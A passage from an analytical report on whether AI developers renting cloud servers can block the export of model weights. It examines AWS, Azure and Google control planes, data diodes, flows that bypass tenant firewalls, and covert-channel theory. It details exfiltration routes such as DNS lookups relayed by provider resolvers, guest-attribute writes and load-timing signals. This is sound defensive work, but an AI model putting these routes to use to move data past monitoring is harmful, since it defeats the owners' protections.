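# Can a cloud tenant impose a one-way boundary? Provider control planes and the protection of AI model weights

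## What a cloud tenant rents, and what a one-way boundary is

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, train and run many of them on rented computers. The owner is often a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle that runs very large data centers around the world. The AI developer is its tenant. The tenant's most valuable property on those machines is the weights of its models, which a thief could copy like any other file. One proposed defense is a one-way boundary around the machines, which lets data in but does not let the weights out. Military and industrial networks have used such boundaries for decades. They are harder to apply in a cloud, because the provider has to send commands to the machines and get reports back from them through systems the tenant does not control.

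Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. To produce text, a language model turns its input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program that does this is fairly short and mostly public. The weights hold nearly everything the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

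The size of the file depends on the number of weights and how precisely the developer stores them. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at that precision, or one terabyte if the developer rounds each weight to a single byte. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so "a few terabytes" is a guess at the order of magnitude. A few terabytes fit on one portable disk, and a ten-gigabit network link, which is ordinary in a data center, carries two terabytes in under half an hour.

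As of December 2026, the leading developers rent from many providers at once. OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, announced on March 31 that it uses the clouds of Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services (AWS), CoreWeave and Google. In November it added six years of capacity from the smaller TensorWave, as Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, wrote on April 6 that Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and that it also trains on Google's and Nvidia's chips. In May Anthropic rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center, and listed Microsoft and Fluidstack among its other suppliers. In August it signed with Volta, a cloud company about a week old, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic as a developer. According to a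 stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), it trains its own Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity across both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centers, and Meta both builds its own sites and rents. Anthropic also plans to set up data centers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

### One server, from the request to the bill

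A developer rents an accelerator server, a computer with ordinary processors and several chips, often eight, built for AI arithmetic. AWS has described in some detail how its rental service, EC2, handles a server. Other providers arrange the hardware differently but must do the same jobs.

A tenant's engineer starts by sending a request to the provider's control plane, the systems that create, configure, schedule, monitor and remove what customers rent. The term comes from network routers, as AWS explains in *Control planes and data planes*. A router's control plane creates and distributes the rules that its data plane follows to move packets. In EC2, the control plane handles a request by finding a physical machine with room, allocating network interfaces, preparing a storage volume, generating credentials and adding the tenant's firewall settings, called "security group" rules. The tenant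 chooses these settings, but the provider's systems store and apply them.

The order then has to reach the machine. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a modern EC2 server has a main board, which runs tenants' programs, and one or more Nitro Cards, which are small computers with chips and firmware designed by AWS. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the control plane. Whenever the machine boots, a security chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has verified the firmware. The Controller also loads the hypervisor, a thin layer of software that can divide one machine among several tenants, and passes it the start command. The hypervisor then sets aside memory and processors and assigns the accelerators. A tenant can rent the whole machine without a hypervisor, which AWS calls bare metal mode, but the cards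 stay in place.

From this point the server belongs to the data plane, the part of a cloud that does the customer's work. The tenant's program reads the weights from storage into the accelerators' memory and starts training the model or answering questions with it. The program's data moves directly between the server and the storage and network devices that the Nitro Cards provide, bypassing the control plane, but it still passes through hardware that AWS designed and can update.

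A server in this state needs few commands. Capital One, a bank that builds on AWS, points out in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* that the EC2 control plane can fail or be off altogether without affecting servers that are already running. A tenant might therefore ask for a server whose management link is cut once the work has begun. A single machine could run this way for a good while. Large training runs are harder to run this way because somebody has to diagnose faults and swap in working machines. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on some 16,000 chips, about one every three hours.

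So the management link normally stays up and carries traffic both ways. The provider uses it to send commands to launch or terminate and to receive operational telemetry, which shows whether its machines are healthy. AWS can also replace the cards' firmware and the hypervisor while a program is running, with almost no effect on the program. This is good practice for fixing security flaws quickly, but it also means the provider can change the software between the tenant and the outside world.

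Most data-center servers also have out-of-band management, a separate path through which an operator can reset or reflash a machine whatever its main processor is doing. Operators need it because a crashed machine cannot respond to commands over its normal connection. It usually runs through a small chip on the board, the baseboard management controller. In servers that have this controller, AWS connects it privately to the Nitro Cards, and the security chip acts as a firewall between the controller and the main processor and controls the reset pins of both. The tenant gets a limited out-of-band path of its own, a text console for troubleshooting a server that will not boot. A boundary on only the server's main network cable would not cover any of these paths.

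When the tenant is finished, it sends a terminate command by the same route as the launch command, and the provider sends a bill. The billing plane is the set of provider systems that measure use and charge for it. They typically record the type of server, how long it ran, how many gigabytes the tenant stored and how many left the provider's network. Each of these measurements passes a very small amount of information outward.

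How much metering a provider needs depends on the contract. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its agreements with SpaceX, in the filing that Willison quotes, set a price of $1.25 billion a month after an initial period at a lower price. A provider charging a flat fee could in principle bill without metering usage, though it would still want the telemetry.

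### How a data diode works

An ordinary optical link can send light in both directions, but a data diode has only the equipment to send it in one. In the common design that AWS describes in *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?*, a single strand of fiber has one transmitter at the sending end and one receiver at the other. An intruder who controls every program at the receiving end still cannot send anything back along the fiber, because that end has no light source.

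Most software works poorly over a one-way link. TCP, the protocol beneath web pages and most file transfers, begins with a two-way handshake, and the receiver then acknowledges what arrives so that the sender can resend what was lost. *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways*, by the vendor Waterfall Security, notes that plain diodes work only with connectionless protocols, in which the sender transmits without waiting for a reply. The usual remedy is a unidirectional gateway, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a combination of hardware that is "physically unable to send any information at all back" and software that replicates databases and emulates servers. One program on the sending side acknowledges the data in place of the distant server and sends it through the fiber. Another on the receiving side rebuilds the file or database for users there. Since the sending program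 cannot detect whether a packet arrived, designers typically add redundancy, for instance by transmitting everything twice.

A diode is one kind of cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that moves data between networks of different sensitivity. Engineers call the more sensitive network the high side and the other the low side. AWS also discusses a second kind, the guard, which passes data in both directions. A guard is typically a single server with a hardened operating system and a separate network card for each side, and it checks everything that crosses against rules written for that installation. It suits networks that need replies, but its users have to trust the inspection.

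A diode's direction determines what it protects. An inward diode lets files and commands enter the high side and lets nothing leave. A malicious program that an attacker smuggles in may read every secret there, but it cannot send any out over that link. It can still do damage inside. An outward diode lets data leave and lets nothing enter. A power station can use one to send sensor readings to head office while, in the words of Training Camp's glossary entry *What is Data Diode?*, making it "impossible for return traffic or remote commands to reach the protected side." Nobody can operate the turbines from the internet through that link, but any data on the plant's network can leave through it.

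Keeping the weights from leaving requires an inward diode, which lets data in but not out, but cloud management as providers now practice it needs traffic in both directions. An inward diode on the management link would admit the provider's commands but block telemetry, meter readings and confirmation that a command had worked. An outward diode would let those reports out but block the commands, and the weights could leave over the same link.

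The tenant also needs to send data out for its own business. A server that answers customers' questions has to send the answers out, so a complete inward diode suits only a cluster used for training, storage or research. Even a training cluster must eventually send its finished weights to the machines that will serve them. For a cluster that serves the public, the nearest substitute is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time. The cap slows a thief down, and how much this helps depends on how low the cap can be set.

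### Three things people call "one-way"

Sometimes "one-way" means only that one side may open a connection. A typical office firewall lets staff open connections to websites but stops strangers from opening connections to the office computers. Data still flows both ways, since every web page arrives as a reply. EC2 servers have an internal version of this, which AWS calls a "passive communications design." The Nitro Cards refuse any attempt by code in the hypervisor to contact them first, and raise an alarm. This removes an easy route for an attacker who has got into the hypervisor. But it does not limit how much a reply may contain, so a program that can only reply can still leak a lot of data if something on the other side keeps sending it requests.

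In other cases a rule forbids the reverse flow. A firewall setting can drop every outgoing packet, including replies, for as long as it stands. But anyone who can edit the rule can restore the flow, even if the rule passed every test the day before. In a cloud, that includes the tenant's administrators, anyone who steals their credentials, and the provider, whose control plane stores and applies the rule.

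In the strict sense, a one-way boundary has no physical return path. *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?*, by Owl Cyber Defense, which sells diodes, contrasts firewalls, which are software that needs frequent maintenance, with diodes, whose mechanism "cannot be modified or forced to operate in an unintended way." That claim holds for the fiber but not for the room around it. A technician can lay a second cable, and the management controller may have its own connection. A strict one-way boundary therefore has to account for every path out of the machine.

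Official definitions do not always distinguish these meanings. NIST's entry for *Data Diode* covers any network appliance or device that lets data travel in only one direction and gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for it, but the separate definition of a gateway requires hardware that cannot send anything back. A buyer who reads only the broader entry could accept a device that relies on a setting to block return traffic.

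A cloud tenant has nowhere to install its own hardware for physical separation. In the traditional layout that AWS draws, the cross-domain solution sits inside one of the two networks, and that network's owner protects and administers it. A tenant can rent one-way transfer from the provider, as users of the AWS Diode service do, or seek more say over the hardware through dedicated clusters or a site of its own. Large tenants already have some influence over construction. OpenAI owned no data center when James described its position in Tom's Hardware, but it had design authority over every campus it occupied. A tenant in that position could ask for a diode in the building plans, though another company's workers would still maintain the cables.

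### Who might try to take the weights

A boundary can hold against one attacker and be useless against another. Five matter for the evidence on cloud security:

- An outsider has broken into the tenant's systems. This attacker works from a distance with stolen credentials and can do whatever their owner could, including changing firewall rules if the owner had that right. The hardware stays out of reach.
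- A tenant employee decides to steal the weights, or gives in to pressure. The employee knows where the weights are, has a legitimate reason to touch them, and may be one of the people who set the rules.
- A provider insider, an employee or contractor of the cloud company, has physical or administrative access to the machines. Such a person may be able to attach a device, move a cable or load altered firmware, within whatever limits the provider places on its own staff. At the Colossus sites, the provider's staff work for a company that trains a competing model.
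- An outsider has taken over the provider's control plane. This attacker can issue commands that look like the provider's own, possibly to thousands of machines at once, but cannot walk into the building.
- A state acts on the provider, either by law or covertly. A court order can compel a company to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. An intelligence service can recruit a technician or tamper with equipment before delivery, and it has the patience to combine several of these methods.

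A tenant can use the provider to protect itself against its own staff and anyone using their stolen credentials. For instance, the provider can enforce a rule that no single employee of the tenant can change. This gives little protection against a provider insider, an intruder in the control plane or a state with power over the provider, because the provider controls the rule that is supposed to restrain it. Against those attackers, the tenant needs a barrier that the provider cannot remove unnoticed, even though the provider owns the building and the machines and usually holds the only set of keys.

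## Provider documents: what crosses the edge of a rented server

A tenant who wants to close every way out of a server first needs a list of them. The providers' technical documentation supplies much of that list, because customers' engineers have to know what will break when they block something. Amazon describes its hardware in the most depth, in a February 15 whitepaper on the security of its Nitro servers (AWS 2024). Microsoft's and Google's guides are more useful on the traffic that a customer's firewall cannot stop.

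### One gateway, and a hypervisor with no network

The Nitro Controller, the server's only gateway to the control plane, takes commands from a dedicated management network. According to AWS, every caller on that network must prove its identity cryptographically, and the Controller logs every call. Each of Amazon's internal services may use only the commands its job requires, so a break-in at one service should not give an attacker the powers of the others.

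The hypervisor sits behind this gateway and can do much less than an ordinary hypervisor. It has no networking stack (the software that sends and receives network traffic), no general-purpose file system, and no shell for typing commands. It takes instructions from the Controller over PCIe, the internal connection between the cards and the main board. A malicious program that broke out of a tenant's virtual machine into the hypervisor would have few tools there and would still have to get through a Nitro Card to reach any network.

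These measures mainly protect Amazon and its customers from a hostile tenant. AWS also states that no person or system, including its own staff, can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory, and that maintenance staff have only a limited set of logged commands, none of which exposes customer data. These claims are more believable because the design makes Amazon's own work harder. Its engineers cannot debug some rare faults on the machine where they occur, and have to reproduce them with the customer on separate test hardware. But Amazon also writes and signs the firmware that enforces the restriction. AWS (2026) cites an outside review and a formally verified component to support its claims.

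### Attaching a disk, step by step

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes what happens when a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a running server, a routine operation that involves identity checks, key management and storage. The disk is a volume in EBS, Amazon's network storage service, so its contents are stored on other machines.

1. The tenant's engineer sends an "AttachVolume" command. AWS checks the engineer's identity and whether that identity may attach volumes.
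2. The EC2 control plane reserves a device on the server's storage card. The EBS control plane supplies the details needed to reach the storage servers, along with an encrypted copy of the volume's data key, which unlocks the contents.
3. Only Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) can decrypt the data key. The EBS control plane sends it there, together with a public key that belongs to this one physical server. KMS checks that the engineer's identity also has permission to decrypt.
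4. KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the server's public key and sends it to the Nitro Controller over an encrypted connection.
5. The storage card decrypts the data key and holds it in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, for as long as the volume stays attached. The Controller then instructs the hypervisor to give the new disk to the tenant's virtual machine.
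6. The tenant's programs read and write. The card encrypts every block before sending it to the storage servers.

The first five steps move small messages, nearly all toward the server. Amazon's system can use the tenant's key only after a recent request from the tenant, so by design an employee with access to only the storage servers would find nothing readable.

The sixth step opens a two-way path big enough for the weights, over the storage card's own connection to EBS. The tenant's firewall rules apply to its network interfaces, so they do not cover this path. An intruder with the right credentials could attach an empty volume, copy the weights onto it, detach it and attach it to another machine. Encryption would not prevent this, since the intruder would be using the volume as an authorized customer. The tenant's defense is to deny its own staff and programs permission to attach volumes,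 and Amazon's control plane enforces that denial.

A tenant can add its own encryption in the operating system, so that the Nitro Card receives only encrypted data. This helps against someone who reads the provider's disks or the card's memory, but a program that can already read the weights on the server can still copy them.

### One-way initiation

AWS's *Passive communications design* applies to the Nitro Cards as well as the hypervisor. Code in the hypervisor cannot initiate contact with the cards, and no component starts an outbound connection to a control plane, a management system or a cloud service during normal operation. The Controller waits for an authenticated command, carries it out and returns the result.

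The rule also covers data that a server would normally send unprompted, such as logs of the commands the Controller has received and the measurements of each server published by CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. The control plane collects both by polling the Controller, which means sending it a request at regular intervals and getting the latest data in reply. If a Controller tried to open a connection on the management network, AWS would treat this as a firmware bug or a break-in and alert an operator.

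This makes an attack easier to spot. An intruder who has taken over a card cannot simply connect to their own machine through the management network, and both ends reject messages with invalid parameters. The intruder would have to fit a stolen file into fixed-format replies.

Data still leaves the server with every poll. If the control plane requests measurements of processor load, a malicious program could run the processor hard for a minute to signal a one and leave it idle for a minute to signal a zero. The Controller would report the load accurately, in the correct format and only when polled, but anyone able to read the measurements could decode the message. A data diode would block the reply. The passive design also gives no protection against an attacker who has taken over the control plane, because that attacker sends the requests.

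The firewalls that tenants configure have the same limitation. AWS describes its security groups as stateful, meaning that the reply to an admitted request may leave regardless of the outbound rules. Even if a tenant deleted every outbound rule, the server could still send data to anyone allowed to connect to it. Google Cloud's *VPC firewall rules* states that customers cannot configure a rule to deny the responses to a connection they have allowed. A new rule on Google's firewall also affects only new connections, so a tenant that noticed a theft in progress could not stop it by adding one. AWS offers another filter, the network access control list, and notes that adding one that blocks traffic in either direction breaks existing connections.

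### What bare metal removes

In bare metal mode, no other customer shares the main processors, and no Amazon software runs beneath the tenant's operating system for an attacker to alter. This benefits an AI developer worried about a flaw in the hypervisor.

The management path remains even without a hypervisor. The Controller starts, stops and resets the main board through its private link to the baseboard management controller and through the Nitro Security Chip. The chip also prevents the main processors from rewriting the server's firmware, so that one tenant cannot leave altered firmware for the next. Network and storage traffic still passes through the cards, and when the tenant attaches a disk, the storage card signals the processor directly.

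Bare metal servers also start slowly. AWS warns that one can take 20 minutes or more to become reachable, because it usually boots fully and checks all its hardware and firmware.

### Traffic that the tenant's firewall cannot stop

Some services are so basic to a server that providers exempt them from the customer's firewall. On AWS, security groups do not filter traffic to Amazon's name servers, time service, instance metadata service or DHCP service, which gives each machine a network address. Metadata for container tasks, Windows license activation and the private network's default router are also exempt.

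The tenant's monitoring tools have similar gaps. Flow logs record which addresses a server exchanges traffic with, but according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*, they omit lookups sent to Amazon's name servers and traffic for DHCP, instance metadata, the time service and Windows activation. Other records may be missing because of AWS capacity limits or internal errors. A tenant can also copy packets to an inspection machine, but according to AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations*, this does not work for metadata, time, DHCP or Windows activation traffic. A program could therefore exchange messages with the metadata or time service without any of the three tools stopping or recording it.

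#### Amazon: names, metadata and time

Name resolution matters most because its messages can reach the public internet. Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. On AWS, a resolver on the Nitro Card receives the query and answers from memory if it can. Otherwise, according to AWS's *Route 53 VPC Resolver availability and scaling*, it forwards the query to a group of resolvers outside the tenant's network, which contact outside name servers over the internet. The tenant cannot intercept the query on that path. Since the Nitro Card sends this query outward unprompted, the passive communication rule evidently covers management traffic but not the services the cards perform for tenants.

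A thief can exploit this by registering a domain and running its name server. Malicious code on the rented machine looks up names under that domain that each contain a fragment of the stolen data. Amazon's resolvers pass these lookups to the thief's name server, so the rented machine needs no internet connection of its own. Amazon limits each network interface to 1,024 packets a second across DNS, metadata, time and licensing combined. According to AWS's *Understanding Amazon DNS*, customers cannot get this limit raised, although a machine with more interfaces gets a larger total.

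The tenant can close this path by turning off a setting called "enableDnsSupport" for its private network, which stops Amazon's resolver from serving that network. Ordinary firewall rules can't do this. With the setting off, the tenant loses Amazon's private host names, any private domains it has set up in Amazon's DNS service, and the private names through which its servers reach other Amazon services. It can run its own name server instead, and flow logs do record traffic to that server. A less drastic option is Amazon's separate DNS Firewall, which filters queries that pass through the resolver.

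The instance metadata service runs locally on each server. It gives the server information about itself, such as its identifier and network settings, and can issue temporary credentials for other Amazon services. A tenant can disable it for any server, though AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns that programs relying on it will break. Someone with sufficient rights can turn it back on while the server is running, unless the tenant has a policy against that. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* also suggests using a firewall inside the operating system to block some or all programs from reaching it.

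The server sends the time service requests for the current time and receives replies. A tenant could also block the service's address in the operating system and use another clock. However, an intruder with administrator rights on the server can delete rules like this.

#### Microsoft: one address for the whole platform

Microsoft's Azure cloud puts several of these jobs behind a single address, 168.63.129.16, which is the same in every region. Microsoft's *What is IP address 168.63.129.16?* lists the address's uses. A virtual machine gets its own network address through this address and can use it to look up names. Azure's load balancers, which spread requests over many machines, use it to check each machine's health. The VM agent, a Microsoft program inside the customer's virtual machine, uses it to report that the machine is ready.

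The agent's traffic uses ports 80 and 32526, and the tenant's network security groups do not apply to it. The tenant's routing rules do not apply to the platform's address either, so the tenant cannot divert the traffic through an inspection machine. Microsoft argues that the communication is safe because only Azure's internal platform can send messages from that address. This protects the virtual machine from forged messages but does not limit what a program inside it might send to the platform.

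Azure's exemption for DNS is narrower than Amazon's, because a customer can block DNS with one ordinary firewall rule aimed at the label "AzurePlatformDNS". Customers can also block the health tests, which makes them fail.

Removing the agent closes more of the path. The agent carries out commands that the control plane sends in packages called extensions, which can install monitoring tools, reset passwords or run a script inside the machine. According to Microsoft's *Disable or remove the Linux Agent from VMs and images*, a customer who gives up extensions loses these functions and others, such as Azure's backup service. The customer can keep the agent and turn extensions off in the control plane, but the same command can turn them back on. Uninstalling the agent is more secure because it removes the program that carries out the commands.

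Even without an agent, a machine must report that it is ready. Microsoft explains how to build an agentless image for a confidential virtual machine, which keeps its memory encrypted, and includes a replacement program that sends this report. The script in Microsoft's *Creating generalized images without a provisioning agent* sends two identifiers and the word "Ready" to the platform address, trying up to five times and stopping at the first success. An agentless machine therefore needs very little outward reporting, but it still gets its network address through the platform address. Azure also can no longer fully automate adding and removing such machines as demand changes.

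Microsoft has also added a way to restrict which programs inside a virtual machine may use these services. Previously, a firewall rule inside the machine reserved the agent's channel for administrators, but the platform would have accepted requests from anyone who got around the rule. Microsoft says that under its newer Metadata Security Protocol, a local proxy must sign each request and the platform rejects unsigned ones. This makes the services harder for ordinary malware to use, but an intruder with full control of the operating system could probably use the proxy's signing secret, since the proxy runs inside the same machine.

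#### Google: the metadata server

Google Cloud always lets a virtual machine reach its metadata server, at 169.254.169.254, regardless of the customer's firewall rules. Google calls the server essential to the machine's operation. It supplies configuration details and network addresses, and warns of maintenance so that software can prepare for an interruption. According to Google Cloud's *Guest environment*, Linux machines also send it some of their name lookups.

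Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* states that metadata queries and their answers never leave the physical host. However, an optional feature called guest attributes allows data to leave through the metadata server. Any program in the virtual machine, even one without administrator rights, can write a value there, and a user outside with the right permission can read it. Each value can hold up to 256 kibibytes, about a quarter of a million characters, and Google limits each machine to ten queries a minute. Writing a value from inside is free, so it would not show up in the bill.

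Google leaves guest attributes off by default, and Google Cloud's *Setting and querying guest attributes* explains how a customer can forbid them across a whole organization, which a developer guarding weights should do. These guides describe no equivalent way to turn off the metadata server. Google advises customers to sandbox any program that should not reach it, which means running that program in a restricted environment inside the machine. The tenant is therefore responsible for this barrier, because the cloud's own firewall does not provide it.

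### Scheduling, updates, faults and bills

A large AI cluster also needs a scheduler, software that assigns jobs to machines and moves them when a machine fails. Google rents out a managed version of Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, and runs its control plane. The machines have to connect to that control plane over TCP port 443. A customer who blocks all outbound traffic may therefore have to add an exception, according to Google Cloud's *Automatically created firewall rules*. The tenant can block this connection, unlike the one to the metadata server, but then the control plane cannot manage the machines. A tenant that wanted no such exit would have to run the scheduler inside its own boundary.

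Firmware updates travel in the other direction. AWS cryptographically signs its updates to the Nitro Cards and the hypervisor, but its description of the process includes no step where the tenant approves them. An inward diode would let every update through, including one that changed what the cards send out.

The provider's fault reports leave the server when the Controller answers polls. The serial console, which the tenant uses for troubleshooting, is another exit because any program allowed to write to it can send text out. The tenant's network firewall does not cover the console, so protection depends on who has permission to read it.

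Amazon publishes far less about how it meters use. The control plane can calculate an hourly charge from the times it started and stopped a server, without any message from the machine. Charges for the amount of data stored or transferred require counts from the systems that handle the data. Neither kind of charge requires access to the weights, but a program can change the figures on the bill by varying how much it stores or sends.

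Billing data leaves even GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government agencies and their contractors. AWS describes GovCloud as physically and logically separate from the commercial cloud, with rules requiring US persons on its staff. But every GovCloud account comes with a standard account in the commercial cloud. AWS manages all GovCloud activity, usage and payment through that standard account, and makes the billing information available only in the commercial cloud. A customer whose staff may work only in GovCloud has to copy the billing reports back into GovCloud.

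Usage records therefore routinely leave the more protected environment. The owner of the standard account can also use it to recover access to the GovCloud account, so an attacker who took over the standard account might gain a route into the protected one. Products that providers design to run disconnected need a different way to meter usage.

### The flows side by side

The table lists the main flows. "Both" means requests and replies carry data in opposite directions. "None described" means the providers' documents mention no setting that lets a tenant block the flow.

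| Flow | Direction of data | Who initiates | Can the tenant block it? | What breaks if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, stop and configuration commands (AWS) | In, with results out | Provider's control plane, often at the tenant's request | Only by limiting its own users' permissions | Nobody can start or change servers; running ones continue |
| Health data, metrics and command logs (AWS) | Out | Control plane, by polling | None described | The provider cannot see faults; monitoring stops |
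| Disk reads and writes (AWS) | Both | Tenant's programs | Yes, by denying permission to attach volumes | Programs lose their network disks |
| Disk keys (AWS) | In | Control plane, after an authorized request | Yes, by withdrawing permission to use the key | New encrypted disks cannot attach |
| Firmware and hypervisor updates (AWS) | In, with results out | Provider | None described | Security fixes stop |
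| Name lookups (AWS) | Both, and on to the internet | Programs on the server | Yes, with a network setting or the DNS Firewall; not with security groups | Private names and some connections to Amazon services |
| Instance metadata (AWS) | Both | Programs on the server | Yes, with a setting for each server; not with security groups | Programs that need configuration details or credentials |
| Time (AWS) | Both | Server's operating system | Only inside the operating system | The clock drifts unless the tenant supplies another source |
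| VM agent's channel (Azure) | Both | Agent in the virtual machine | Partly, by removing the agent; not with security groups | Extensions, including backup and monitoring |
| Load balancer health tests (Azure) | In, with replies out | Azure | Yes, with a firewall rule | The load balancer cannot tell which machines are healthy |
| Metadata server (Google Cloud) | Both | Programs in the virtual machine | Not with firewall rules; the tenant can sandbox programs | Configuration and basic network services |
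| Guest attributes (Google Cloud) | Out | A program writes, and an outside user reads | Yes; off by default | Status reports from software in the machine |
| Managed job scheduling (Google Cloud) | Both | Machines in the cluster and the scheduler | Yes, with a firewall rule | The scheduler cannot manage the machines |
| Serial console (AWS) | Both | Tenant's engineer | Yes, by denying permission | Troubleshooting a server that has lost its network |
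| Usage records | Out | Provider | None described | Billing by use |

Many of these controls help against an intruder who has only taken over a program on the server. Such an intruder cannot switch Amazon's DNS back on without credentials for the control plane. The controls marked "yes" protect much less against an attacker inside the provider, because the provider enforces most of them. Tenants have no control over some flows, including the most powerful one, firmware updates.

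### What the documents leave out

All of these documents describe how the providers intend their systems to work, so a bug, a configuration mistake or an undocumented maintenance tool would not appear in them. The Nitro whitepaper is also nearly three years old. AWS may have replaced the firmware it describes many times since, and readers outside the company cannot tell from the text which details have changed.

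Amazon explains the hardware through which it manages a server, whereas the Microsoft and Google Cloud guides cited here mostly describe what a customer sees from inside a virtual machine. Those guides show which addresses a firewall cannot block but include little about the management hardware underneath. Amazon's material mentions "operational telemetry" but doesn't list the measurements or how often the control plane collects them. A tenant would need both to estimate how much a program could leak through the telemetry.

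None of these documents covers SpaceX, CoreWeave or Volta, from which leading AI developers also rent. Their machines need commands, repairs and updates too, but the Nitro design is Amazon's own. A tenant cannot assume that another company's servers have a single gateway or that they do not open outbound management connections. The tenant would have to get an equivalent inventory from each supplier and check it against the machines.

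## Theory: how much can leak through management and billing traffic

Long before cloud computing, computer scientists worried that bills could leak data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs another party's program on confidential data. The operating system can block the program from reading files the customer has not shared. But the program needs some of the data to do its job, and its owner may have written it to send that data back to them. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. A developer guarding weights has the same problem with any program that can read them, because an intruder or a dishonest supplier may have altered it.

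The program could write to a file that its owner reads later, or send the owner a message. It could also encode data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take "more far-reaching measures". One such bill reveals very little, but a cloud provider may meter thousands of servers around the clock.

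Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes, and a cloud has examples of all of them:

- Storage channels use anything the system keeps that one program can write and another can read. In a cloud these include disk volumes, the names and labels of rented resources, and Google's guest attributes. Lampson thought such channels fairly easy to block once found, but hard to find. In one of the paper's examples, two programs communicate through nothing more than whether a file is open.
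- Legitimate channels exist to carry information out, but a program can hide extra information in them. Lampson's example was the bill. Health reports and confirmations of commands belong here too.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A program can vary how heavily it uses a disk, for instance, and another program can notice the slowdown. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero, though perhaps very slowly.

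Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the customer decides in advance what the program will feed into them. He compared it to a purchase order, where the customer works out the price from published specifications and the vendor can take the job or refuse it. A flat fee for reserved servers masks a cloud bill, because nothing the program does can change the amount. Health reports are harder to mask, since a report with contents fixed in advance would be useless for finding faults. Masking a covert channel may mean slowing the program down or adding fake disk activity, and Lampson warned that the overhead could be high. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit the channel's capacity.

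All of this depends on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, which enforces the rules. The customer cannot confine the supervisor, so has to trust it. In a cloud, the provider's hypervisor, cards and control plane have that role. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government manual, excludes channels that only administrators or operators could exploit, because these people "must be trusted anyway" and have easier ways to leak secrets. A tenant worried about a provider insider cannot assume that the provider's administrators and operators are trustworthy. The calculations below therefore apply mainly to a malicious program inside the boundary whose partner outside can read the bills or monitoring data, perhaps through a stolen account.

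### Noninterference, and why a reply breaks it

The computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer gave one-way flow an exact definition, called noninterference. As Rushby (1992) puts it in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

The formal version compares two runs of the same machine. Take any sequence of actions α by everyone using the system, and let v be the observer who should learn nothing about the high side. Write purge(α, v) for the same sequence with every high-side action deleted. The system is secure if, for every α and every action a that v might take next,

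output after α, then a = output after purge(α, v), then a.

Suppose the observer is the provider's control plane and the high side is every program that can read the weights. For nothing to leak, the control plane would have to receive exactly the same data whether or not those programs ran. A fixed monthly fee meets this requirement, but a processor-load reading does not. Neither does a truthful report of whether the job has crashed, because a program can crash on purpose.

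Even an empty reply can leak information through its timing. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, studied messages sent from a low side to a high side. If the high side never acknowledges them, the sender cannot tell whether to resend a message or whether the receiver has crashed. If it does, a malicious program on the high side can signal by timing the acknowledgements. The program and its partner on the low side first let the buffer between them fill up, so that each new message has to wait until the high side removes an old one. The program can then send a zero by keeping the delay before a reply as short as possible, or a one by doubling that delay.

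Kang and Moskowitz calculated the capacity of this channel. If the shortest delay is τ, a channel with two possible delays carries about 0.69/τ bits per unit of time, and using more delays brings the figure closer to 1/τ. With a shortest delay of one millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years over one connection, but only about nine days over 10,000 servers with one connection each. Management commands are normally much rarer than a thousand a second, so they would leak data far more slowly.

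Their remedy was a device called the Pump. It stores each message and acknowledges it on the high side's behalf, after a random delay based on the high side's recent speed. This keeps ordinary traffic at normal speed while making the timing of acknowledgements a poor signal. In *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) planned it as a separate hardware box and noted that it suits only applications that can work with very little information coming back. It could confirm that a command had arrived but not carry a health report.

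A unidirectional gateway built around a data diode avoids even this leak, because its sending-side program acknowledges data before it enters the fiber. The control plane would then receive confirmation that the gateway had received the command "start server 412", but not that server 412 had started. The provider needs some information from inside to learn that.

Rushby also covers policies that allow such exceptions. In his example, an encryption device must leave the address on each message readable so the network can deliver it. The policy therefore lets information pass from the secret side to the network only through the encryption unit or a named bypass. A tenant could treat a telemetry filter as such a bypass and try to prove that no other route exists. Rushby notes that specifying what the bypass itself must do is a separate problem, so the tenant would still have to work out how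 much the filter lets through.

### Dividing the size by the capacity

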